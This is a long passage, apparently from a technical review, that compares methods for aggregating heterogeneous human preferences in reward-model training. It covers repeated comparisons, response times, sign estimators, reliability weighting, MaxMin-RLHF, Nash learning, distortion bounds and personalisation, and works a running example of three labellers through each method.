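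In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculated how many repeated comparisons a developer needs. In their setting, people compare AI models on various tasks, and each person judges the same two models on the same task d times. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

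Estimating each person's gap from their own answers and then averaging the estimates can give a biased result. If someone's true gap is 1, the largest possible, errors can only pull their estimate down, and adding more people does not remove this bias. The number of repeats then has to grow at least as fast as 1/Δ². Dropping the upper limit causes a different problem, because anyone who chooses the same model every time has infinite log-odds.

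One of Aiyer and Shao's solutions gives each person a finite score instead. If x wins W of the d comparisons, the score in units of choice noise is

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

With three comparisons, for example, three wins score 1.83 and two wins score 0.5. If the person chooses x with probability p, and q is 1 − p, the expected score equals the first d terms of a series for the log-odds:

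ln(p/q) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

The table applies this formula to the three labellers.

| Comparisons per person | Farah and Gus, in favour of x | Hana, in favour of y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.634 | 1.636 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 2.43 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 2.94 |

With one comparison, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so the method reproduces the pooled result. Y takes the lead at three comparisons.

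The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ. To detect a difference half as large, the developer needs a fixed number of extra answers from each person and about four times as many people. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better than logarithmic growth, because for any d there are two populations that rank the models differently but cannot be distinguished with d comparisons.

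They also found a way to reduce the average number of repeats. Since p^k is the chance that x wins k comparisons in a row, a developer can estimate each term of the series directly from runs of wins. The developer asks each person for a random number of comparisons and scales up the later terms to compensate for the people who stopped early. In simulations with Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, this took an average of between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person.

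These methods require each person to vote repeatedly on the same pair for the same task, and existing datasets rarely come close to providing this. Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 contained about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The repeated votes must also be independent. A labeller who remembers her first answer and gives it again will appear to have a stronger preference than she does.

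Aiyer and Shao assume that the noise in people's choices is known and is the same for everyone. Without this assumption, we could use more repeats to measure Hana's 2.94 more precisely, but we still couldn't compare it with Farah's 1.00. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 doesn't supply a common unit either, because a person's utilities don't have to reach 0 or 1.

### Timing the answers

People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate average utility from a single answer per person, without recording who gave it.

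They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A person comparing x with y builds up evidence over time. The total starts at 0 and fluctuates randomly, but it also drifts at a rate v, which equals u(x) − u(y). The person chooses x if the total reaches a threshold b, and y if it reaches −b. If we ignore response times, this is the Bradley–Terry model:

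P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

Choice noise is therefore 1/(2b), and choices alone reveal only the product of b and v. Response times help separate b from v, because a cautious person with a weak preference takes longer to choose than an impulsive person with a strong one, even when both choose x equally often.

Echenique and colleagues assume that all labellers share one threshold, whose value they estimate first. The fastest answers are the most informative for this, because evidence can seldom reach a distant threshold quickly. For a large number λ, the average of e^(−λt) over all response times t depends mostly on those answers, and

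b ≈ −ln(average of e^(−λt)) / √(2λ)

Echenique and colleagues combine two values of λ to make the estimate more accurate. Each answer then gets a weight that depends on its response time, with a plus sign if the labeller chose x and a minus sign if she chose y. If b is 1, an answer after 0.25 units of time has a weight of about 3, one after 0.5 units about 1, and one after a full unit about 0.16. They prove that the average of these signed weights approaches the average utility difference as the number of labellers grows, whatever the mix of preferences.

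In simulations with a true average difference of 0.25, a threshold of 1.25, and between a thousand and a million labellers, the error of the response-time method kept falling as the sample grew. The error of a pooled Bradley–Terry model eventually stopped falling, even though the model was given the true threshold. The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so these results test the statistical method but not whether real people make choices that way.

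They also used 13,793 choices by 98 participants in a 2019 experiment. Each choice was between a smaller sum of money today and $10 after a delay of between one day and a year. The researchers described each person's preferences by two numbers, one for money and one for delay, and took the average across participants as the target. They could compare only the direction of this average, not its size. With 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998 (an error of about 4 degrees), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 (6 or 7 degrees) for pooled choices.

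This is an improvement, but it does not test whether people's utilities are comparable. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices and averaged the results to get the target, so the target already expresses each person's utilities in units of that person's own choice noise.

### When people have different thresholds

Echenique and colleagues present response times as a way to get the comparability between people that d'Aspremont and Gevers showed is needed to add up utilities. But response times reveal only how strong a preference is relative to a threshold. The comparability comes from assuming that people share the same threshold, which Echenique and colleagues say amounts to assuming a common temperature, or equal choice noise.

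Their appendix considers the case where thresholds differ, in which the threshold estimate approaches the lowest threshold in the population because the least cautious people answer fastest. The effect on the sum can be large. If half the labellers have a threshold of 1 and half have a threshold of 2, the method uses 1 for everyone. According to the weighting formula, a small preference held by a cautious labeller then counts for only about a ninth of its true size, because the method treats her caution as indifference.

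If the thresholds are close together, the error is small. If they differ between known groups, such as people using different labelling software, the developer can estimate one threshold per group. This doesn't correct for differences within a group, and Echenique and colleagues say that one answer per person is not enough to estimate thresholds that vary freely.

Even a separate threshold for each person would not give a common unit. The model assumes that the random fluctuations in evidence are the same size for everyone. If one person's fluctuations, drift and threshold all doubled, their choices and response times would stay the same, but their utility difference would double.

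Reading time complicates the method further, but if everyone takes the same extra time to read the responses, a modified version can estimate that time and subtract it. Echenique and colleagues leave open how to handle reading times that vary between people, as happens when labellers compare long texts.

### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) requires no new data but assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For every person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount.

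Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. If two responses have the same average utility, the deviations on either side cancel out and each response wins half of the comparisons. Raising one response's average utility increases its share above half. The developer therefore only needs to know which response each majority prefers, and can find this by training the reward model to agree with as many recorded choices as possible. The usual loss function also fits the percentages, so the size of one majority can distort the ranking of other responses.

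Aouad and colleagues show how the distortion arises when utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. Pooled training then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over their choices, where p is the probability that they choose one response over the other. The weight is about 0.20 for someone who typically splits 73 to 27 and 0.05 for someone who splits 95 to 5, so each unit of the first person's utility counts about four times as much. They consider this undesirable because it gives less weight to the people who care most. However, if some labellers choose more consistently because they are careful, not because they care more, measuring utility in units of choice noise overstates their utilities, and the lower weight partly corrects for this.

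The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated personas based on the survey answers of real Americans. For 43,834 pairs of responses, the language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response over the other. They then fitted a utility function to each persona and averaged these functions to get the target.

| Method | Angle from the target | Pairs ranked differently from the target |
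|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 63° | 11.6% |
| Sign estimator | 42° | 8.2% |

The personas' preferences were not perfectly symmetric, so the method can work despite some asymmetry. Increasing the variance of their preferences twelvefold raised the share of pairs ranked differently to 18.2% for pooled training and 11.2% for the sign estimator. As in the money experiment, though, the target is an average of individually fitted scores, which assumes equal noise.

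The sign estimator does not help with Farah, Gus and Hana. Most of their choices favour x, so it ranks x first, as pooling does. Aouad and colleagues criticise pooled training with a similar example, in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 and the other 30% prefer the alternative by at least 3. With only those two options, their own method makes the same mistake. The symmetry assumption rules out cases where a minority has strong preferences and the majority has weak ones, which is where majority choice and average utility are most likely to conflict.

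Differences in noise do no harm if they are unrelated to people's views, but they matter if one side is noisier than the other. Suppose half the labellers are like Farah and half are like Hana, so their utilities are symmetric around the average. Most of their choices favour y. If everyone's noise is 1, average utility favours y too. But if the people like Hana have a noise of only 0.2, they prefer y by 0.59 while the others prefer x by 1, so average utility favours x. The choices are the same in both cases, so the sign estimator selects y in both.

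Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify using average utility as the target, adding the condition that society treats users symmetrically. Like Karni and Weymark's impartiality condition, this symmetry condition leads to equal weights only once someone has chosen a unit. Aouad and colleagues also note that their utilities concern definite outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's come from preferences over lotteries.

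### Learning which preferences are strong

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, uses evidence about the strength of preferences but avoids comparing that evidence between people when it is unreliable. A developer groups the comparisons, usually by labeller, and ranks each group by a sign of strength, such as how quickly the labeller answered. The developer then trains the reward model so that the gaps between its scores for the two responses follow the same order. If Hana made one choice after two seconds and another after ten, the first should correspond to the larger gap. Only the order within a group matters, so a labeller who takes twice as long over every answer has no less influence.

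In simulations where groups of labellers worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared texts, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2.

| Sign of strength | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 52.6% |
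| Agreement among four labellers | 55.6% |
| Strength stated by the labeller | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |

Response times did no better than random numbers. Within a typical labeller's work, they had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among labellers, so they mainly reflected how much there was to read. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the labelling form was partly responsible, because labellers also used it to give ratings and written justifications. Times from a simpler form might be more useful, but these results cast doubt on using response times to measure preferences between long texts.

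Agreement worked best. Its score combines how widely people share a preference with how strongly they say they hold it, counting a slight preference as half of a clear one. Opposing preferences cancel out. If four people all slightly prefer a tidier layout, the score is half the maximum. If two clearly prefer one answer and two clearly prefer the other, the score is zero, however much each side cares. A method that relies on agreement therefore gives little weight to the conflicts that a utilitarian sum is supposed to settle.

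Sorting within each labeller's own comparisons avoids this problem but leaves out the information needed to add up utilities across people. It can show that Hana cares more about accuracy than about tone, but not whether she cares more about accuracy than Farah does. ResponseRank also fits one utility function for everyone, so its better scores do not show that it recovers the average of different people's utilities.

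### Weighting labellers by reliability

Other researchers estimate how noisy each labeller is and give less weight to the noisy ones. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, assume that every item has one true score, s, and that labeller i chooses x over y with a probability that rises with

γ_i × (s(x) − s(y))

where γ_i is the labeller's precision. They estimate the scores and precisions together, fixing the average precision at 1. When precision varies between labellers, they prove, this gives more accurate scores than treating everyone as equally precise.

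They designed the method for questions with a right answer, such as how much work a delivery route involves. They attribute disagreements between couriers to expertise and explicitly set aside the satisfaction of individual preferences. Unequal weights are reasonable for such questions because the aim is to establish a fact, not to serve each courier's interests.

The same method can give some people almost no weight when it is applied to preferences. Suppose Farah, Gus and Hana make equally many comparisons of x and y. The model has to put one response ahead for everybody. The best fit puts y ahead, treats Hana as precise and gives Farah and Gus almost zero precision, as if they were guessing. Reversing this would take five labellers like Farah, and Hana would then have almost no weight. The method can separate noise from utility only because it assumes that everyone has the same utilities,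 which leaves no conflict between them to settle.

Several recent methods for training language models carry a similar risk:

- *RE-PO* (2025) gives lower reliability to labellers whose choices conflict with the preferences that the model is learning.
- *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also reduces the influence of comparisons that are "ambiguous or controversial".
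- *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own reliability, on the assumption that most comparisons are reliable and that the minority that does not fit may be wrong.

These methods help against careless or dishonest labelling. But a labeller with unusual values can look just like a careless one, and if the methods give that labeller less weight as a result, the sum no longer counts everyone equally.

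*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a fairer test of reliability, which checks whether a person gives the same answer when the question is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its options reordered. Someone who consistently disagrees with everyone else can pass. But less consistent labellers would still count for less, even if the outcome matters just as much to them.

*Labels have Human Values* (2026) replaces the common temperature with a separate one for each group of people who share certain values. This is more realistic than assuming everyone's choices are equally noisy. But each group can also have its own reward scores, so a sufficiently flexible model still cannot separate the noise in a group's choices from the strength of its preferences.

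### Checking where the common unit comes from

Better data can remove sampling error and some of the distortion from pooling, but every method for recovering average utility still needs an assumption that makes utilities comparable between people. A reviewer can test how much the result depends on that assumption.

The simplest check is to rescale one group's estimated utilities, as if its choices were more or less noisy than the developer assumed. The developer should report the point at which the winner changes, such as the 0.68 for Hana's noise, along with any evidence about whether noise differs that much.

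For response times, the reviewer can multiply all of one group's times by a constant. Suppose the developer estimates a separate threshold for each person, and the three labellers' thresholds are initially equal. If Hana takes c times as long over every answer, her estimated utility difference falls by a factor of √c. Once c exceeds about 2.2, x wins instead of y, even though her choices are the same and she may just read more slowly. Another warning sign is that estimated preferences weaken as texts get longer.

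Other methods need different checks:

- **Sign estimator.** Ask a sample of labellers the same questions repeatedly. If one side of a disagreement is much more decided than the other, the symmetry assumption is doubtful.
- **Preference strength.** Shuffle the signs of strength and train again. If the results are about as good, the signal is not helping.
- **Reliability weights.** Compare the average weights of people with different views. If dissenters have low weights on questions of taste or value, the method is treating disagreement as error.

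The reviewer should also ask how the developer obtained the "true" average utility in any test. If it is an average of scores fitted to each person's choices, a method can match it perfectly and still give some people too much weight.

A developer can avoid assuming equal noise by openly choosing a common unit. For example, everyone could repeatedly compare the same two benchmark responses, such as a correct answer and an irrelevant one, and the developer could count that improvement as the same gain for each person. Suppose the benchmark gap is 2 units of noise for Farah and Gus and 4 for Hana. Dividing their gaps between x and y by these figures gives 0.50 each for Farah and Gus and 0.74 for Hana, so x wins by 1.00 to 0.74. Each person's noise cancels out if it is the same in both comparisons. But if Hana's benchmark gap were also 2, y would win by 1.47 to 1.00, so the developer has to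 defend the choice of benchmark.

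## Rules that replace the equal-weight sum

A developer can avoid defending a common unit by giving up the equal-weight sum. But some alternatives require even more comparisons between people, and all of the alternatives treat people as equal in some respect.

### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, adapted the worst-off rule to human feedback. Their method has four steps:

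1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each labeller to the group whose reward model best predicts that labeller's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to its own group's choices, and repeat until the groups settle.
4. Train the language model. At each stage, find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the model to raise it.

The paper proves that a pooled reward model must differ from each distinctive group's own reward model by at least some minimum amount, and that this minimum is larger for smaller groups. This is a reason to fit separate reward models, but it doesn't show that the worst-off group should get priority, because a developer could fit separate models and then add up their rewards.

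In one experiment, 80% of simulated labellers wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones. This was an easy test, since a short review can also be positive.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate labellers with conflicting tastes. When one group was ten times the size of the other, a pooled reward model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's. The researchers then compared the trained models' responses with the original model's on 50 prompts. On one dataset, the new method's responses won 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. Pooled training won 56.0% and 52.0% with equal groups, and 55.1% and 45.1% with groups of ten to one. The comparison with equal groups is fairer because the new method was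 also trained on equal groups. With so few prompts, the differences could partly be chance.

Shirali and colleagues ruled out the worst-off rule because it depends on which group is worse off, and choices contain no information about this. Statisticians set the zero point of the scores by convention, for instance by making the scores add up to zero, as Wu (2022) recommends in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*.

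Suppose Farah and Gus form one group, which prefers x by 1.00, and Hana forms another, which prefers y by 2.94. The language model can produce x with any probability, and we ignore the penalty for departing from the original model. The table gives each group's scores for x and then y under three conventions.

| Response or average set at zero | Farah and Gus | Hana | Probability of x under the rule |
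|---|---|---|---|
| The group's least preferred response | 1, 0 | 0, 2.94 | 75% |
| The average of the two responses | 0.5, −0.5 | −1.47, 1.47 | 50% |
| The group's favourite response | 0, −1 | −2.94, 0 | 25% |

All three rows fit the same choices. The developer's convention about zero therefore decides how often Hana gets the response she wants.

The objective that Chakraborty and colleagues call egalitarian gives priority to groups, whatever their size, rather than to individuals. Hana would have the same influence if the other group had a thousand members. A person the model serves badly gets no priority if the rest of their group is doing well. The number of groups, which the developer chooses, can therefore matter as much as the rule.

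### Using only majority votes

Nash learning from human feedback does without utilities. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people choose the first over the second. They then look for a language model that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

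maximise, over models π, the lowest win rate of π against any rival π′

No model can guarantee more than 50%, because the rival could be an identical copy. The solution guarantees exactly 50%, and game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium. Despite the shared name, the rule is unrelated to the Nash product.

With two responses, the model always produces the one the majority chooses. Farah, Gus and Hana choose x in 50.4% of their comparisons, so the model always produces x.

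With three responses, majorities can form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, each of three types of people has a preference about only one pair. The first type prefers y to x, the second prefers x to z, and the third prefers z to y. If these types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, then y beats x, x beats z and z beats y. A pooled reward model gives x a slightly higher score than the others, so training that simply maximises the score produces only x. Nash learning produces x and y 34% of the time each and z 32% of the time. A small change in the population changes these percentages slightly, but it can switch the output of score-maximising training entirely from one response to another.

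Nash learning is also less sensitive than Borda count to which responses labellers see. In the earlier example where pooled training switched from y to x as z became more common, Nash learning always selects y, because y beats both x and z head to head. The equilibrium can be hard to reach in practice. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in a simple method that trains a model against itself, and proposed a more stable version.

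*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) keeps a single reward function but tests ways of learning it against conditions from voting theory. The reward must be a weighted sum of a response's features, so the scores of different responses cannot all be set independently. Standard training can then rank a response below one that every labeller considers worse. It can also contradict the majority on some pairs even when a permitted reward function would agree with the majority on every pair. The paper's alternative considers the responses that a permitted reward function could rank first, and picks the one with the most head-to-head majority wins. It fills each later place in the same way, with an added condition that protects unanimous preferences.

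Neither approach requires anyone to compare gains or levels. Both give people equal votes as long as everyone makes the same number of comparisons, but neither protects a large minority from a slightly larger majority with weaker preferences.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

A utilitarian might accept a rule that ignores strength of preference if it never lost much average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a rule's distortion:

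distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility achieved

A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best possible value to the value the rule achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the rule always achieves at least half of what was possible.

They place everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same choice noise, τ. If c is 1/τ, the central quantity in their results is

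D = (c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

Suppose someone choosing between a response of utility 0 and one of utility 1 picks the worse one 1% of the time. Then c is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34. If they pick it only 0.1% of the time, D is about 3.46.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D, no matter how many people take part. Nash learning achieves D exactly, and pooled training does worse.

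| Setting | Nash learning | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|
| The model can depart freely from the original | D | More than D, at most D² |
| The model must stay close to the original | D | Can grow exponentially with c |
| As above, and the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently | D | No upper limit |

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that 18.7% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while everyone else gives the special response 0 and all the others 0.1. When c is 4.6, every response wins about half of its comparisons with each of the others, so one answer per person cannot reveal which response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.187, compared with 0.081 for the rest. If there are many responses, a rule relying on such answers will almost always miss the special one and achieve less than half the possible average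 utility. Asking the same people repeatedly can reveal the special response, but Gölz and colleagues show that D is still the limit for any rule that seldom selects a response that loses every majority vote.

Nash learning produces a model that wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. If that rival's average utility were more than D times as high, the rival would win more than half of the comparisons between them, so the ratio is never more than D.

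Pooled training can go wrong when labellers compare responses that the trained model will hardly ever produce. Suppose 96% of people give x a utility of 0.2, y 0 and z 1, while the other 4% give y 1 and the rest 0. Suppose also that almost every comparison involves z. Then x beats z 4.4% of the time and y beats z 4.9% of the time, because the 4% strongly prefer y. Pooled training therefore scores y above x, although y's average utility is 0.04 and x's is 0.19. This does no harm if the model can produce z, which scores far above both. But if the original model almost never produces z, and the new one has to stay close to it, training moves probability from x to y. Nash learning moves probability from y to x, because x beats y by 69% to 31% in a direct vote.

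These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much utility a typical model loses. The ratio also depends on where zero is. Adding 1 to every utility in the first example would leave all the choices the same but reduce the ratio from about 2.3 (0.187 to 0.081) to about 1.1 (1.187 to 1.081). A developer can run Nash learning without comparing people, but the claim that it loses little average utility requires a common unit and a meaningful zero, and Gölz and colleagues assume both.

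### Random dictatorship and limits on harm

A random dictatorship draws one person at random for each question and gives the response that person prefers. Farah, Gus and Hana would get x two-thirds of the time. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that this rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. People can gain by exaggerating under the range rule, but under a random dictatorship a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and an honest report then gets them the response they prefer.

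The developer does not need a separate model for each person, because a single model that gives x with a probability of two-thirds has the same average effect on everyone as separate models would. Ordinary pooled training is similar. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the questions in training match those in use, a model that chooses between two responses according to its predicted probabilities serves everyone as well, on average, as letting a random labeller choose. The pooled model gives x 50.4% of the time instead of 67% because Farah and Gus sometimes choose y when they are drawn as labellers.

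Random dictatorship gives everyone an equal chance of deciding, however much they care. If Farah, Gus and Hana's fitted scores are treated as utilities, the rule gives Farah and Gus 0.17 more each than a coin toss between x and y, and Hana 0.49 less, so the total is lower than with the coin toss. If Hana's preference were a hundred times stronger, she would still get y only a third of the time, and the rule's distortion has no upper limit.

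The losses were smaller in real data. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a utility function to each person's choices in four datasets and compared the sum of utilities under the rule with the highest possible sum.

| Subject of the choices | Share of the highest sum lost |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Responses from language models | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% |
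| Trolley problems, about whom a vehicle should spare | 41.8% |

Losses were smaller where majorities were larger. The food data came from only 19 people, and the language-model data came from 2,387. All the figures depend on comparing individually fitted scores across people, which again assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

Another way to protect people is to keep the sum but limit how badly anyone can do:

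maximise Σ w_i u_i, subject to u_i ≥ b_i for every person i

Here u_i is person i's gain over a model that chooses at random between the two responses, and b_i is that person's floor. On a single question with two opposed sides, floors of zero allow only a coin toss. Suppose instead that Farah, Gus and Hana can each lose up to 0.2. The equal-weight sum favours y, so the best permitted model gives y as often as the floors allow, 70% of the time. Farah and Gus then lose 0.2 each and Hana gains 0.59.

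The result is the same as maximising a sum that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor, with the floors determining the weights. In the example, Farah and Gus each get a weight of 1.47 and Hana gets 1, so the two responses tie at 2.94. If the developer raises a common floor as high as it can go, the rule becomes a version of the worst-off rule.

With many questions, people can lose on some and win on others, so floors leave more room to raise the sum. In the language-model data, some people did worse than under random choice when Wojtowicz and colleagues maximised the sum, used pooled training or ran a random dictatorship. Floors prevented losses beyond the chosen limit, but raising them reduced average utility, mostly because accommodating a few people's preferences greatly reduced other people's utility.

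A floor requires no comparison between people if it is zero or a fixed share of the most each person could gain. A floor of −0.2 for everyone requires a common unit, as does the sum itself. Using random responses as the starting point is also an ethical choice, because if random responses would harm someone badly, the floor protects that person only against something worse.

### Separate responses for separate users

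These conflicts arise because everyone gets the same model. If x and y are two ways of explaining a recipe, Farah and Gus can have x and Hana can have y, and nobody has to compare their gains. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half of the users assign two responses utilities of 1 and 0, and the other half assign them 0 and 1. Any single model achieves an average utility of 1/2, but a model that adapts to its users achieves 1.

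Personalisation gives everyone equal control over the responses they receive, however strong their preferences are. It can still leave people unequally well off. It also works only when a response mainly affects the person who asked for it, so it cannot settle which of two patients should get a kidney.

The developer also has to learn what each user wants, often from very few comparisons. It can learn from groups of users, but people belong to several at once, and 20 overlapping groups could produce about a million combinations, too many to learn separately. Brodkey and colleagues keep one lottery over responses for each group and give each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. Each comparison a user makes updates all of those lotteries.

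Under the same assumptions as Gölz and colleagues, they prove that with one comparison per person, this method's distortion approaches at most D for every group at once. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups, but halving a group's size about doubles the total number of people required. If a group's members share a favourite response and the model is free to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

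Tests of the method used the ratings that 3,369 people gave four coffees and the ratings that a language model, playing different people, gave six answers to a science question. The tests treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group, measured against the best single lottery for that group.

| Method | Coffee | Answers |
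|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| All responses equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

With the coffees, choosing at random served the worst-served group better than Nash learning did, because Nash learning raised average utility partly by making some groups worse off. The researchers selected the groups using a reserved sample of the ratings, so this advantage might be smaller for groups chosen without that information.

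Groupwise distortion compares each group's outcome with what that group could have had, so it expresses a different kind of equality from MaxMin-RLHF. A group that finds every response poor can have a distortion of 1, which would give it no claim to more help, although the worst-off rule might put it first. Combining people within a group still raises questions about comparison and equality. If Farah, Gus and Hana belong to the same groups, they get the same lottery.

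### Standards that people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles rather than aim to satisfy people's combined preferences. The people affected could negotiate and accept these standards. A driving system would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would promote its user's interests within limits that protect others.

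Part of their case is that a labeller who marks a response as harmful is usually applying a standard rather than reporting what would make her own life go better. If most labellers fail to notice a certain kind of insult, adding up their answers will not show how much it hurts people. The people it targets may know more about the harm, which is a reason to give their judgements extra weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over a system that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users say they would enjoy it and a sum of users' preferences would favour building it. The reason could be either respect for the copyright holders' claims or that everyone would accept such a policy on reflection.

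They argue on practical grounds that people are more likely to agree on standards for a particular kind of system than on a single scale for measuring everyone's gains. A company or government that optimised humanity's combined preferences would also hold enormous power, and would have little incentive to use it impartially. Where people cannot agree on standards for a system that has little effect on anyone but its user, each person can use a separate system.

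The fairness of an agreement depends on the conditions under which people reach it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider two accounts of fairness. The first requires that everyone benefit relative to a fair starting position and that the terms treat the parties symmetrically. This avoids a common unit of utility, but somebody has to choose the starting position, just as somebody has to choose the default in the Nash product. For example, users must offer copyright holders something if the holders start with a right to refuse, but the holders must pay users to stop copying if users start with a right to copy.

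On the second account, a standard must be one nobody could reasonably reject. To tell whether an objection is reasonable, we usually have to compare what different people stand to lose. The authors make such a comparison when they say that one person's severe illness should count for more than another's inconvenience from wearing a mask. They deny only that utility theory can justify these comparisons without further ethical argument.

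The proposal therefore moves the questions of comparison and equality to the negotiation. Comparisons become easier because the parties can discuss broad kinds of burden and give reasons without measuring every gain. Equality depends on who takes part and whose objections count. These questions remain even if the agreement is hypothetical, because a developer who predicts what people would accept has to decide how much bargaining power each person would have.

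### Comparability and equality in each rule

The table lists which comparisons between people each rule requires and what the rule treats as equal. It includes the equal-weight sum as a baseline.

| Rule | Comparisons required | What it treats as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | Gains | Every unit of gain, whoever receives it |
| Worst-off group first | Levels and gains, with a common zero | Groups' claims to a minimum, whatever their size |
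| Nash learning | None to run it; gains and a meaningful zero to limit its distortion | People's votes between any two responses |
| Ranking by majority wins | None | People's votes between any two responses |
| Random dictatorship | None | People's chances of deciding |
| Sum with limits on harm | Gains for the sum; none for limits based on each person's own prospects | People's protection from loss, then every unit of gain |
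| Separate models | None if responses affect only the user | People's control over their own responses |
| Groupwise learning | None to run it; gains and a meaningful zero to limit its distortion | Groups' claims to a share of what they could have had |
| Agreed standards | A fair starting position, or rough comparisons of burdens | People's standing in the negotiation |
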